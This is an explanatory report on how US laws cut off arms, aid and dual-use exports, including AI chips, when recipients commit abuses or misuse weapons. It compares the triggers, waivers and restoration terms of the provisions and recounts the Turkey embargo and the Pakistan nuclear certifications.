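# Conditioning arms and technology exports on recipient conduct: statutory cut-offs, waivers and their use for AI

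## What does it mean to tie a transfer to the recipient's conduct?

The United States sells, licenses and gives weapons to other governments, and it licenses the export of civilian technology that an army could also use. Officials approve most of these transfers case by case, but some statutes forbid a transfer once a stated condition holds, for instance once the recipient's soldiers have used American weapons against civilians. Such a provision, called a cut-off, can give the recipient a reason to avoid abuses and can keep the supplier from contributing to them even if they continue.

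Congress wrote most of these provisions with rifles, aircraft and foreign aid in mind. Advanced AI chips are exported through one of the same channels, but under a different statute.

### The four routes out of the country

In a government-to-government sale, called a Foreign Military Sale, the foreign buyer deals with the US government. The buyer sends a letter of request, the State Department approves the sale on policy grounds, and a Pentagon agency carries it out under a signed Letter of Offer and Acceptance, either from military stocks or by buying from a manufacturer. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 governs this route. *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, puts the total for this system in fiscal year 2024 at $117.9 billion, of which allies and partners paid $96.9 billion themselves.

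A foreign government can also buy directly from an American company, which then needs a commercial arms licence from the State Department under section 38 of the same Act. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), the department authorised $226.8 billion of these sales in fiscal year 2025, 13% more than the year before. That figure covers authorised sales rather than deliveries, and an export licence lasts up to four years, so it is not directly comparable with the total for government sales.

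Two statutes authorise military grants, which American taxpayers fund. The Arms Export Control Act authorises Foreign Military Financing, money that partners use to buy American equipment. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 authorises military training, gifts of surplus equipment and emergency withdrawals from US stocks, according to *Security Cooperation Legislation and Policy*, a textbook from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University. *Transfer of Defense Articles* (Lucas and Vassalotti, 2020) treats the two Acts as jointly governing every transfer of American defence articles, including commercial sales, so a restriction in the 1961 Act can also apply to a sale that the recipient pays for in full.

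The last route is the dual-use licence, for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review an application and recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes through an escalating dispute process, and the bureau records the result. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes complaints from the reviewing agencies that the bureau had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard licence terms. The dual-use items GAO describes include advanced semiconductors, and the government has restricted their export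 to China because they could help China develop AI-powered military systems.

The 2018 Act largely lets the executive decide which items to control and which foreign persons to list. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the president "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction, in part through a list of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy. The Act does, however, give the system a permanent legal basis. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) recounts that the Act's predecessor lapsed in 2001, after which the controls relied on a presidential declaration of national emergency.

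Some conditions on conduct apply before any weapon is transferred. A government that wants to buy arms from the United States, or to receive a military grant, must first promise not to pass the equipment to anyone else, to use it only for the agreed purposes, and to guard it about as well as the United States would. Inspectors then check compliance through the Golden Sentry programme for government sales and the Blue Lantern programme for commercial ones, and the Commerce Department runs its own end-use checks. Officials can judge misuse against these promises, but the promises do not by themselves determine what happens after a breach.

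Officials on all four routes can already refuse a transfer because of the recipient's conduct. The Commerce Department can deny a licence, and the State Department can decline to approve a sale. A cut-off requires officials to refuse, and how strictly it binds them depends on the drafting.

### The parts of a cut-off

Take an invented clause, shorter and tidier than real ones:

> (1) If the armed forces of a recipient country use a US-supplied weapon to attack civilians,
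> (2) and the Secretary of State determines that they did,
> (3) or reaches no decision within 60 days of receiving a credible report of the attack,
> (4) no agency may sell, license or grant any further weapon to that country,
> (5) except mine-clearing equipment.
> (6) The President may waive this prohibition for 180 days by reporting to Congress that a transfer is vital to national security.
> (7) The prohibition ends when the Secretary certifies that the country has prosecuted those responsible.

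The *trigger* is the attack on civilians with a US-supplied weapon. This trigger is narrow, and it requires proof that the weapon came from the United States, which may be hard to get where an army mixes equipment from several suppliers. If the trigger covered any attack on civilians, investigators wouldn't have to trace the weapon, and the condition would apply to far more recipients.

The next element is the person who *finds the facts*, here the Secretary of State, whose formal finding that the triggering conduct occurred is called a determination. This choice is awkward because the Secretary's department also approves arms sales and manages relations with the recipient. A drafter could assign the finding to someone else, or lower the threshold from a formal determination to "credible information", as Congress did in its ban on aid to abusive military units.

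Readers of a statute can easily overlook *what happens if nobody decides*. In the invented clause, if the Secretary makes no decision within sixty days, the effect is the same as a finding. Without that line, the prohibition would read just as strictly, but arms transfers would continue for as long as the Secretary put off the decision.

The *consequence* here is a complete stop to new weapons. A milder one could halve the aid or stop only the type of weapon involved. The clause also leaves unclear whether "sell, license or grant" covers a shipment that the recipient ordered before the attack, which lawyers would dispute.

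An *exception* puts some transfers, here mine-clearing equipment, outside the prohibition from the start, so they need no waiver. A *waiver* lets the president permit any other transfer, but the president must give a reason and tell Congress, and must do both again after 180 days. The provision's strength depends heavily on how strict the standard for that reason is.

*Restoration* is how the recipient becomes eligible for weapons again. It must prosecute those responsible, and the Secretary must certify that it has. Without such a provision, a recipient that did everything asked of it could still get new weapons only through a waiver or a new Act of Congress.

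### Finding bad conduct afterwards, or certifying good conduct first

The invented clause allows transfers until someone finds misconduct. A statute can instead forbid transfers until an official certifies good conduct. The two rules could set the same standard of conduct, and they would produce the same results if officials applied it promptly and honestly to every recipient. But if officials do nothing, transfers continue under the first rule and remain forbidden under the second.

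Officials often find it easier to do nothing, because a finding against a partner government offends it, may end a sale, and commits them to a version of events that others will dispute. If a transfer stops only when officials find abuse, delay lets it continue, and those who want it stopped must push for a decision. If a transfer can proceed only after officials certify good conduct, delay blocks it, and those who want it must get someone to sign. Doubt about the facts likewise helps the recipient under the first rule and hurts it under the second.

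Congress has tried both versions on the drug trade, and Storrs (2002) describes the change in *Drug Certification Requirements and Congressional Modifications in 2001-2002*. From 1986 to 2001, with some adjustments, the law required the president to name the main drug-producing and drug-transit countries each year and to withhold half of their US aid until he certified that they were cooperating fully or had taken adequate steps of their own. A country that was not certified lost most of its aid, apart from counter-narcotics and humanitarian help. The United States also had to vote against its loans in the multilateral development banks, and the president could add trade penalties. These measures lasted until the country was certified. The president could also certify a country on grounds of national interest, which had the effect of a waiver.

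Many governments resented the yearly review, Mexico's most of all, even though Mexico passed every time. Its president, Vicente Fox, told Congress in September 2001 that "trust requires that one partner not be judged unilaterally by the other." A year later Congress reversed the default, so that countries could receive aid unless the US president ruled against them. The president still had to list the main drug countries, but now he had to designate those that had "failed demonstrably" to make substantial efforts over the previous twelve months, and only they lost aid. The new law kept a waiver for aid vital to the national interest and a way for countries to regain aid if they later made the effort. It also let the president use the old procedure instead.

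Certification had not been severe in practice. In March 2001, in the last round that Storrs reports under the old rules, President Bush certified 20 of 24 countries as fully cooperative and passed Cambodia and Haiti on national-interest grounds. Only Afghanistan and Burma failed. But the old system did produce a signed judgement on each country every year, which opponents could attack in public. Members of Congress introduced resolutions against Mexico's certification in five years between 1987 and 1999, though none overturned it.

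Certification is also a weaker check if it happens only once. Before any country can receive US security assistance (the military grants, sales, credits and training that US law covers), the president must find that supplying it will strengthen American security and promote world peace. According to the Defense Security Cooperation University, the president needs to make this finding only once per country. Although the law requires approval in advance, that requirement no longer hinders a government that qualified decades ago.

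### What a recipient does, and who or where it is

A conduct-based restriction depends on what the recipient does, while an identity-based one depends on who or where the recipient is. The Pentagon textbook's list of aid restrictions includes both kinds. The conduct-based ones apply to recipients that use child soldiers, block American humanitarian aid or leave parking fines unpaid in New York City, among other things. The ban on aid to communist countries is based on identity, and names North Korea, China, Cuba and Vietnam among others.

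Identity rules are much easier to apply than conduct rules. An exporter or a customs officer can read a destination off a form, but establishing that a particular battalion fired a particular missile at a market takes investigators, access and usually the cooperation of people with reasons to withhold it. However, an identity rule gives the recipient little incentive to behave better, and it can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Vietnam was still on the communist list in the January 2023 version of the statute. The president can set that ban aside only by finding, among other things, that the recipient "is not controlled by the international Communist conspiracy".

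Some rules depend on both the recipient's identity and its conduct. Suppliers check the Commerce Department's Entity List for names, but the government adds a name because it reasonably believes that the person or company has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Because a significant risk is enough, a foreign firm can be listed before it has done anything wrong, which would not be possible under a cut-off triggered only by misconduct.

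### Commitment or room to bargain

Legislators who favour cut-offs want a commitment that the executive cannot trade away. They complain that presidents treat any flexibility as permission to do nothing. The Forward quotes Tom Lantos, as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing the executive of "abusing its waiver authority" and never penalising any of the foreign oil companies that invested in Iran. His committee voted 37 to 1 for a bill to close that loophole.

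The executive's case is that a penalty is useful only if someone can offer to lift it. A column in Foreign Policy (2017) used this argument against a bill that gave Congress a say over relief from sanctions on Russia. It argued that Vladimir Putin could not negotiate with the whole of Congress, and would see no use in honouring the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine if the sanctions looked permanent whatever he did.

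Both examples concern sanctions on adversaries or their business partners, whereas an arms recipient is usually a friend who wants the next delivery, but the same drafting problem arises. I think the two sides are partly worried about different things, since Lantos doubted that the penalty would ever be imposed and the column doubted that it would ever be lifted. A cut-off gives a recipient a reason to change course only if it believes that the penalty will come and that it will end. A firm trigger with a clear path to restoration would partly answer both complaints, but it would not satisfy the executive's wish to trade a suspension for something unrelated, such as a base or a vote at the United Nations.

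Lawfare, a publication on national security law, recommends a middle course in which Congress mandates the penalty but leaves the president some leeway, perhaps through a waiver. The amount of leeway is open to negotiation. The Dispatch, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that when Senator Lindsey Graham proposed new sanctions on Russia, administration officials quietly urged him to add waivers and to replace "shall" with "may" throughout the bill. NewsNation's *House Democrats stall Russia sanctions bill over tariff powers* reports that some House Democrats instead worked to remove a presidential waiver.

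## Which US laws stop arms and aid because of abuse or misuse?

The main US provisions that stop arms and aid because of abuse or misuse fall into four sets. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act applies to governments that persistently commit serious abuses. The two Leahy laws, named after Senator Patrick Leahy, apply to individual military and police units. One covers aid under the State Department's statutes, and the other covers the Defense Department's own funds. Section 620I of the Foreign Assistance Act applies to governments that obstruct American humanitarian aid, and sections 3 and 4 of the Arms Export Control Act apply to governments that misuse American weapons. The provisions overlap, but they cover different transfers and require different amounts of proof.

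### Section 502B and a government's whole record

The main prohibition in section 502B, as given in the U.S. Code's *Military Assistance and Sales* (2010), is on security assistance to any country whose government "engages in a consistent pattern of gross violations of internationally recognized human rights".

The section defines gross violations to include torture, cruel or degrading treatment, prolonged detention without charge and trial, disappearances, and other flagrant denials of life, liberty or personal security. It does not define "consistent pattern", either by the number of incidents or by the period they span. Officials who want to keep supplying a government can therefore accept that every reported abuse happened, even a massacre, and still deny that the cut-off applies.

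The text is also vague about who decides, and no clause requires anyone to rule on a particular country by a particular date. A paragraph that Congress added in 1998 implies that the president decides, because it requires him to give particular consideration to severe violations of religious freedom when he does. The Secretary of State must also send Congress an annual human rights report on each proposed recipient. The State Department must consider the findings of bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, and whether the recipient's government let them investigate freely. But no clause makes the report trigger the cut-off, so the department could describe widespread torture in a country without anyone having to decide whether it amounts to a consistent pattern.

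Where section 502B does apply, it covers more kinds of transfer than the other provisions. Its definition of security assistance takes in:

- military grants and training, economic support, peacekeeping and anti-terrorism aid
- government-to-government sales, credits and loan guarantees
- commercial arms licences for a foreign country's armed forces, police or intelligence services

The ban also covers licences for crime-control and detection equipment under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the predecessor of today's dual-use statute.

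Congress arrived at this wording in stages. It added section 502B in December 1974 as a statement of policy, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances. In June 1976 it removed that exception, required the annual reports and defined security assistance. The key sentence still began "It is further the policy of the United States that, except". In September 1978 Congress deleted the words before "except", which made the sentence a prohibition. A president who supplied an abusive government would now be breaking the law rather than just departing from a policy. But Congress did not require anyone to decide whether the prohibition covered a particular government, so it still took effect only if someone in the executive branch chose to apply it.

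Some statements of this kind never became binding law. The arms sales statute once expressed the sense of Congress that the United States should not approve sales that armed "military dictators" who denied their own people fundamental rights or social progress, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Arms Export Control* (2021). The president could waive this provision for US security. Congress deleted it in 1981.

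The 1978 changes also created two narrower bans. One covers help for police, domestic intelligence and similar forces, along with the crime-control licences, and the other covers military education and training. The president can override either by certifying in writing to congressional leaders that "extraordinary circumstances" warrant it. The main ban has no such certification provision. It applies "Except under circumstances specified in this section", and the only other mention of extraordinary circumstances is in section 502B(c), which lets Congress demand a statement about a country and then vote on its aid. Read literally, the statute gives the president an express waiver for training a country's officers but not for selling it aircraft.

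The rules for restoring aid and arms are similarly uneven. Under a subsection that Congress added in 1979, the president can release development, economic support, peacekeeping and anti-terrorism funds if he finds a significant improvement in the country's human rights record and first reports to Congress. The subsection does not mention arms sales or grants of military equipment. The ban on those lasts as long as the government "engages" in the pattern of abuse, and the text does not assign anyone to declare that the pattern has stopped.

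### The Leahy laws and the individual unit

A finding under section 502B would end sales, grants and training for an entire country, which gives officials a strong reason to avoid making one. The Leahy laws impose a much smaller penalty, barring help only to the unit that committed the abuse. Senator Patrick Leahy first sponsored them in the late 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Leahy Law” Human Rights Provisions and Security Assistance*.

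According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), supporters see the laws as a way to dissociate the United States from objectionable forces and to reward governments that behave better. Washington can do both by barring one battalion while still working with the rest of the army. The unit-level rule also requires less evidence, because it applies after a single gross violation rather than a pattern of them.

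If a defence ministry orders torture throughout the army, a ban limited to units with documented cases still leaves the others eligible for aid. The government can also use its own money to equip a barred unit while American aid pays for the rest of the army.

The State Department's version of the Leahy law, section 620M of the Foreign Assistance Act, forbids assistance to a foreign security force unit if the Secretary of State has "credible information" that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape under colour of law (by someone using official authority), but they can also consider other acts.

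This trigger is easier to meet than the one in section 502B because the Secretary needs only "credible information" of a violation and does not have to conclude that it occurred. The Congressional Research Service calls this "a low evidentiary standard". The fiscal year 2024 appropriations act further defined credible information as information that "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred". Officials could not judge credibility solely on grounds such as whether the source had criticised US policy.

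That definition is less secure than the ban itself, because the ban is permanent law, while Congress writes new appropriations acts each year and can change or drop the definition. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 3 February 2026, according to *ONE NSRP FY26 Congressional Requirements*, a summary by The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. The fiscal 2027 bill, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8595* (2026), was introduced in the House that April. Anyone relying on the definition has to check the act that supplied the money.

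Section 620M contains no waiver. Aid can resume only if the Secretary determines, and reports to Congress, that the foreign government is taking "effective steps" to bring those responsible to justice. This ties resuming aid to accountability more closely than section 502B does, although a government can meet the requirement while prosecutions are still under way.

Some aid, including military financing for Egypt, Israel and Ukraine, reaches a foreign ministry in bulk, before anyone knows which unit will use it. Congress amended the law in 2022 to require the Secretary to regularly give governments that receive such aid a list of barred units. The recipient government must agree in writing to keep the aid from those units, which leaves it to enforce the ban on its own forces. The Secretary must also publish the names of barred units, unless the department tells Congress, case by case and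 with reasons, that disclosure would not serve national security.

The larger gap in the Leahy laws is in which transfers they cover. The executive branch interprets "assistance" in these laws as aid funded by US appropriations. This includes Foreign Military Financing but excludes cash purchases through the US government and direct commercial sales. Buyers used their own money for roughly four-fifths of what went through the government sales system in fiscal year 2024, all of which falls outside the Leahy laws on this reading. A unit that loses US-funded training under these laws can therefore still receive American rifles bought by its government.

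The Defense Department's law, section 362 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, began as a recurring provision in annual defence appropriations and is now permanent. It bars the department from spending money on "any training, equipment, or other assistance" for a unit once the Secretary of Defense has credible information that it committed a gross human rights violation. The Secretary must also ensure that officials fully consider whatever the State Department knows about the unit before they decide to help it.

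This law allows more exceptions than the State Department's. The ban does not apply where the help is necessary for disaster relief or for other humanitarian or national security emergencies. The Secretary of Defense can also waive it in "extraordinary circumstances" after consulting the Secretary of State. Congress receives a report within 15 days after an exception or waiver is used, by which time the training may be over. For a waiver, the report must describe the violation, the circumstances, the help given, and the American and foreign units involved. Without an exception or waiver, aid can resume only after the foreign government has taken "all necessary corrective steps", a stricter standard than the State Department's law, which accepts steps still in progress.

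The Leahy law may not cover some Defense Department programmes at all. Congress has expressly applied it to the department's main authority to train and equip foreign forces. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress added some human rights requirements to two other authorities, which support partners in counterterrorism and irregular warfare, but did not specify that the Leahy law applies to them.

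### Section 620I and American humanitarian aid

Section 620I, which Congress added in September 1996, forbids assistance to a country when it is "made known to the President" that its government "prohibits or otherwise restricts, directly or indirectly," the transport or delivery of US humanitarian assistance. The copy of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* that the Government Publishing Office certified in November 2025 lists no amendment to the section since it was added.

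The section's conduct requirement, as written, is easy to meet. It does not require a pattern of obstruction, a minimum quantity of aid or a bad motive, so a government could meet it by holding food at a port for a long inspection. But the aid must be American, and the government itself must restrict it, so looting by rebels would not count.

Section 620I uses the phrase "made known to the President" without specifying who must inform him or what evidence is needed. The phrase could be read as making the cut-off nearly automatic, because aid must stop once the president knows about the restriction, whether or not he signs anything. But a president who disputes the reports can reply that they made only an allegation known to him. Congress set a standard of evidence in a 2002 law on people and organisations that knowingly transfer certain weapons to Palestinian entities in the West Bank or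 Gaza. The president must determine the facts "based on a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that they are more likely than not to be true, and the resulting ban on aid and sales lasts two years. That ban cannot take effect until the president makes a formal determination. Section 620I does not require this step, but it leaves room to argue about what counts as knowledge.

Section 620I applies to assistance under both the Foreign Assistance Act and the Arms Export Control Act, but it does not define "assistance". Section 502B, by contrast, explicitly lists sales and commercial licences. If officials read "assistance" in section 620I as they do in the Leahy laws, a government that blocks American food aid would lose grants and financing but could still buy weapons for cash.

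The statute's "exception" works as a waiver. Aid can continue if the president determines that this is in "the national security interest of the United States". He must first notify the relevant committees of his intention, the effective date and his reasons. The neighbouring section 620H, on governments that supply lethal equipment to terrorist states, is stricter. It requires the president to report at least 15 days before committing the money, state the amount of aid and explain how it serves the national interest. Section 620I sets no minimum notice period, requires no dollar figure and includes no procedure for restoring aid. Presumably aid may resume when the recipient government stops restricting deliveries, but nobody has to certify that it has.

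### Misuse of American weapons

The Arms Export Control Act began as the Foreign Military Sales Act of 1968, and Congress renamed it in 1976, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University. Section 4 allows buyers to use American weapons only for internal security, legitimate self-defence, stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, regional or collective arrangements consistent with the UN Charter, and peace and security measures that the United Nations requests. Armed forces in less developed countries may also use them for public works and development. Section 502 of the Foreign Assistance Act sets a very similar list for grants.

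Section 4 defines neither "internal security" nor "legitimate self-defense", so much of the argument after an attack will be about how to describe it, even when nobody disputes who fired. An army can claim internal security when it shells a village in its own country, or self-defence when it crosses a border. The list of authorised purposes contains no separate human rights test, so conduct that counts as a gross violation under section 502B might still have an authorised purpose under section 4.

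Section 3(c), in the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, sets the penalty for a country that breaks the agreement under which it received weapons. The penalty requires a "substantial violation", measured by either the quantity of equipment involved or the gravity of the consequences. Grave consequences suffice "regardless of the quantities involved", so a violation involving a single missile could qualify.

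The penalty depends on what the country did. If it used the weapons for an unauthorised purpose, it loses credits, loan guarantees, cash sales and any deliveries still due from earlier sales. If it gave the weapons to someone else without permission, or failed to guard them, it loses only credits and guarantees. A rich government that pays cash would therefore lose little under this subsection for passing American weapons to a third party, unless the transfer also led to a finding of unauthorised use. The subsection does not mention commercial licences.

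The president must report to Congress promptly once he receives information that a violation "may have occurred", a low threshold that triggers only a report. The country becomes ineligible if the president determines that it committed the violation and tells Congress so in writing, or if Congress determines this by joint resolution. The statute sets no deadline for a determination after the report, so deliveries to a suspected government can continue indefinitely. Since November 1999, sales and lease agreements for items on the US Munitions List have had to reserve the United States' right to verify credible reports of misuse. This should help establish the facts, but it does not require a determination.

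Even after finding a country ineligible, the president can allow cash sales and earlier orders to go ahead by certifying that stopping them would have a "significant adverse impact on United States security". Congress can override that certification with a joint resolution. The president cannot make the same exception for credits and guarantees. He can restore eligibility only after determining that the violation has ceased and accepting the country's assurances that it will not recur. Unlike the Leahy laws, section 3(c) does not require the country's government to punish anyone.

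Congress wrote the first version of this cut-off in 1973, when it also required buyers to promise not to use weapons for unauthorised purposes. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the division of powers between president and Congress, the security certification and the current terms of restoration date from 1976.

### How the provisions fit together

The table lists every power to override a cut-off as a waiver, whatever the statute calls it.

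| | Section 502B | State Department Leahy law | Defense Department Leahy law | Section 620I | Arms Export Control Act, sections 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Government engages in a "consistent pattern" of gross violations | "Credible information" that a unit committed a gross violation | "Credible information" that a unit committed a gross violation | Restriction of US humanitarian aid, "made known to the President" | "Substantial violation" through unauthorised use, unauthorised transfer or poor security |
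| **Fact-finder** | President, by implication | Secretary of State | Secretary of Defense | Nobody named, but the president must know | President, or Congress by joint resolution |
| **Transfers covered** | Grants, training, sales, credits, commercial arms licences, crime-control exports | Aid to the unit, but not sales as the executive reads the law | Defense-funded training, equipment and other help to the unit | "Assistance" under both Acts | Credits and guarantees, plus cash sales and pending deliveries for unauthorised use |
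| **Exceptions** | "Circumstances specified in this section" | Effective steps towards justice | Corrective steps, disaster relief, humanitarian or national security emergencies | None | None |
| **Waiver** | "Extraordinary circumstances", for police aid, crime-control exports and training | None | "Extraordinary circumstances" | National security interest, with prior notice | Significant harm to US security, for cash sales and deliveries only |
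| **Restoration** | Significant improvement, for some aid; no procedure for arms | Government is taking effective steps to bring offenders to justice | Government has taken all necessary corrective steps | No procedure | Violation has ceased and the country gives assurances |

Suppose a government orders soldiers from one battalion to block an American food convoy for a week, and the soldiers then shoot six villagers who try to reach the convoy. The government bought the battalion's American rifles from the US government for cash, and an American grant pays for the battalion's training.

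Under the State Department's Leahy law, credible information about the shooting would end the training unless the recipient government moved to prosecute, but it would not stop the next shipment of rifles. Section 502B could stop that shipment, but six deaths in one incident are unlikely to count as a consistent pattern. The Arms Export Control Act could also stop it if the president determined that the shooting was an unauthorised use and serious enough to be a substantial violation. The recipient government would answer that its soldiers were maintaining internal security. The delay to the convoy killed nobody but would have the widest effect on aid, because section 620I would end assistance to the whole country once the president knew of the delay. Whether this cut-off covered rifles bought for cash would depend on what "assistance" means.

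## What happened when cut-offs took effect?

The general penalty for misusing American weapons has rarely been used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, neither the president nor Congress had made a formal finding under section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act since Congress revised the Act in 1976. Washington held back weapons from Argentina, Israel, Indonesia and Turkey by other means, such as suspending deliveries or refusing new orders. Most of the evidence on what happens after a statutory cut-off comes from an embargo that Congress imposed on Turkey by name before the 1976 revision, and from the nuclear laws that stopped arms and aid to Pakistan and India.

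### Turkey, 1975 to 1978

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military junta engineered a coup in Cyprus, an island with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority, and Turkey invaded five days later. The Turkish army took nearly 40% of the island, and more than 200,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes, according to *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. A 1960 treaty gave Turkey a right to intervene if it decided that the island's constitution or sovereignty was under threat. But American law allowed recipients to use American weapons only for a short list of purposes. Senators accused Turkey of breaking the Foreign Assistance Act by using American weapons to attack, according to the Byrd Center's *The Turkish Arms Embargo Part I*.

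Turkey and the United States depended on each other. The United States had supplied 90% of Turkey's military equipment, and in May 1974 the Pentagon had approved plans for another $150 million in grants and $725 million in sales credits over five years. Turkey hosted 26 surveillance stations that tracked Soviet missile and nuclear tests and the Soviet navy's movements in and out of the Black Sea. Earlier in 1974 American officials had considered threatening to cut Turkey's military aid to make it control its opium poppies. The defence secretary's military assistant warned them that sanctions could destroy the leverage they hoped to use.

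President Gerald Ford's administration accepted the embargo reluctantly. On 11 December 1974 the House voted by 297 to 97 to stop all military aid until the president certified that Turkey was complying with the foreign aid and military sales laws, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 1034* (1974). The cut-off took effect on 5 February 1975 and was to last until the president could make that certification. It also covered equipment that Turkey had already bought, which the administration objected to in a fact sheet held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

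Ford (1975), in his *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Assistance to Turkey*, promised to comply fully but denied that the aid had been a favour to Turkey. He predicted that suspending it would impede a just settlement on Cyprus.

Turkey responded by telling Washington and NATO that the embargo itself broke the mutual-assistance clauses of the NATO treaty and of the 1969 US-Turkish defence agreement, according to a secret briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Turkey then gave the United States until 17 July 1975 to lift the embargo or face possible restrictions on its bases. On 24 July the House rejected even a partial relaxation. The argument for keeping the embargo was that the United States could not let a buyer of its arms intimidate it by closing facilities that served both countries, according to a paper kept with Ford's statement on the vote (Gerald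 R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975).

By the end of the month Turkey had acted on its threat, ending the agreement on the status of American forces and taking control of the US installations, according to a Congressional Research Service chronology (2023). American intelligence work at the sites stopped. Time's *Turkey Eyeless in Ankara* reported that satellite photographs previously received in Turkey would now go to stations in Ethiopia, where reception was less clear.

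Ford met the Turkish prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, in Helsinki on 31 July and offered him $50 million in emergency military aid if Turkey restored the base rights, although Turkish officials denied that Ford had named a sum. Demirel refused and held out for the full right to buy American arms, according to press cuttings in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Turkey* (1975) file.

Congress gave way first, when the House voted by 237 to 176 on 2 October 1975 to ease the embargo. Several members who had voted against easing it in July said they had changed their votes because the embargo had failed to bring about a settlement on Cyprus, according to *House lifts arms ban on Turkey*, a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. The new law released weapons that Turkey had contracted for before the embargo, including 24 F-4 fighters, and reopened commercial sales. It allowed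 new government sales to follow if the president certified that Turkey needed the items for its NATO duties. The law still barred military grants.

The text of the new law, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Enrolled Bill S. 2230* (1975), loosened the condition. The December amendment had required Turkey to comply with the laws it had allegedly broken by invading Cyprus. Under the new law, it qualified as long as it observed the ceasefire, added no troops on Cyprus and sent no American weapons there, even if it kept all the territory it had taken.

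In March 1976 the United States and Turkey signed a new defence agreement on American use of installations in Turkey. The U.S. Senate considered the agreement together with the naval vessels and other arms that Turkey would receive under it. Congress ended the rest of the embargo in 1978. Turkish troops stayed on Cyprus, and the Congressional Research Service's 2023 chronology described the occupation as continuing.

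The embargo failed to get the Turkish army to withdraw from Cyprus. No settlement followed when arms shipments resumed either, which weakens Ford's explanation that the embargo was itself an obstacle to peace. He had told Congress in September 1975 that the bill would greatly enhance the possibilities for progress on Cyprus. Turkey seems to have cared more about northern Cyprus than about American weapons, and it could look for weapons elsewhere. *The Political Dilemma of the UK in Arms Supply to Turkey* describes how it turned to other suppliers, including Britain, whose officials debated at length whether to sell.

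### Pakistan and the yearly certification

Congress passed two nuclear cut-offs in the late 1970s. The Symington amendment of 1976 stopped most aid to any country that traded in equipment or technology for enriching uranium outside international safeguards, the inspections meant to keep nuclear material in civilian use. According to Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat*, the Glenn amendment of 1977 applied to countries that, among other things, exploded a nuclear device. It also covered trade in reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from spent fuel and so provides another way to make a bomb.

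Pakistan lost aid under these laws before India did. In April 1979 the Carter administration suspended economic and military aid under the Symington amendment, citing what it considered incontrovertible evidence that Pakistan was secretly trying to build an enrichment plant (Grimmett 2001, *Nuclear Sanctions*). After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help. In 1981 Congress cleared the way for aid on national security grounds, although Pakistan had not given up the plant. Hathaway notes that from 1982 to 1990 aid reached Pakistan only because presidents used waivers.

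The relief came with a package that Anwar (2013), in *US Sanctions Against Pakistan*, puts at $3.2 billion over six years, in economic aid and military sales that included F-16 fighters. Supporters in Washington justified it on non-proliferation grounds as well as by the war in Afghanistan. They argued that with modern conventional weapons Pakistan would feel safer without a bomb, and would have something to lose by building one. On this theory, continuing to supply arms gave the United States more influence than a cut-off that had already happened.

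Congress added two more conditions in 1985. The Solarz amendment barred aid to any country whose government illegally imported nuclear technology from the United States, with a presidential waiver for the national interest. The Pressler amendment applied to Pakistan alone. Before Pakistan could receive American military equipment or most aid in any year, the president had to certify two things:

- that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device
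- that the proposed aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would come to possess one

The first is a finding of fact and the second a prediction. The outcome depended on the meaning of "possess", a word American law had not used of a nuclear device before, according to a 2017 article in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, by a nuclear historian at the University of Lahore. State Department legal advisers worked out a possible meaning in a report that did not state the department's official view. Under their reading, a country possessed a device if it had assembled one, or if it had all the parts but stored them in different places. It did not possess one if it lacked a single essential part, whether it could not make the part or had chosen not to. Pakistan could therefore come within one component of a bomb, and the president could still truthfully certify that it did not possess one.

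Presidents Reagan and Bush certified Pakistan every year from 1985 to 1989, the last time on 5 October 1989. The Soviet army left Afghanistan that year, and in October 1990 Bush declined to sign another certification. Under the amendment, that was enough to stop the money and the deliveries, and he didn't have to accuse Pakistan of anything.

### Punishment or lifeline

Many Pakistanis saw the Pressler amendment as a punishment and a betrayal, because it singled out their country and the United States enforced it only once the Afghan war was over and Washington no longer needed them. When the certification lapsed, Pakistan was the third-largest recipient of American aid, after Egypt and Israel, and by Anwar's account it lost $564 million approved for fiscal year 1991. It also lost 28 F-16s it had partly paid for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001) reports that the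 Clinton administration partly compensated Pakistan in cash and food credits in 1998, eight years after the cut-off, and that the Pentagon was still auditing the debt in 2001.

The historian in Dawn argues almost the opposite, that the amendment saved the aid. In March 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had adopted a harsher text from Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn, which required the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear device nor was developing or acquiring one. Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant, so a president could hardly have signed such a certification. Six days later the committee voted nine to eight to replace the text with the version that became the Pressler amendment. In the historian's account, Pakistan knew about the amendment in advance, consented to it, and clearly understood that the certifications would come for as long as the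 aid package lasted.

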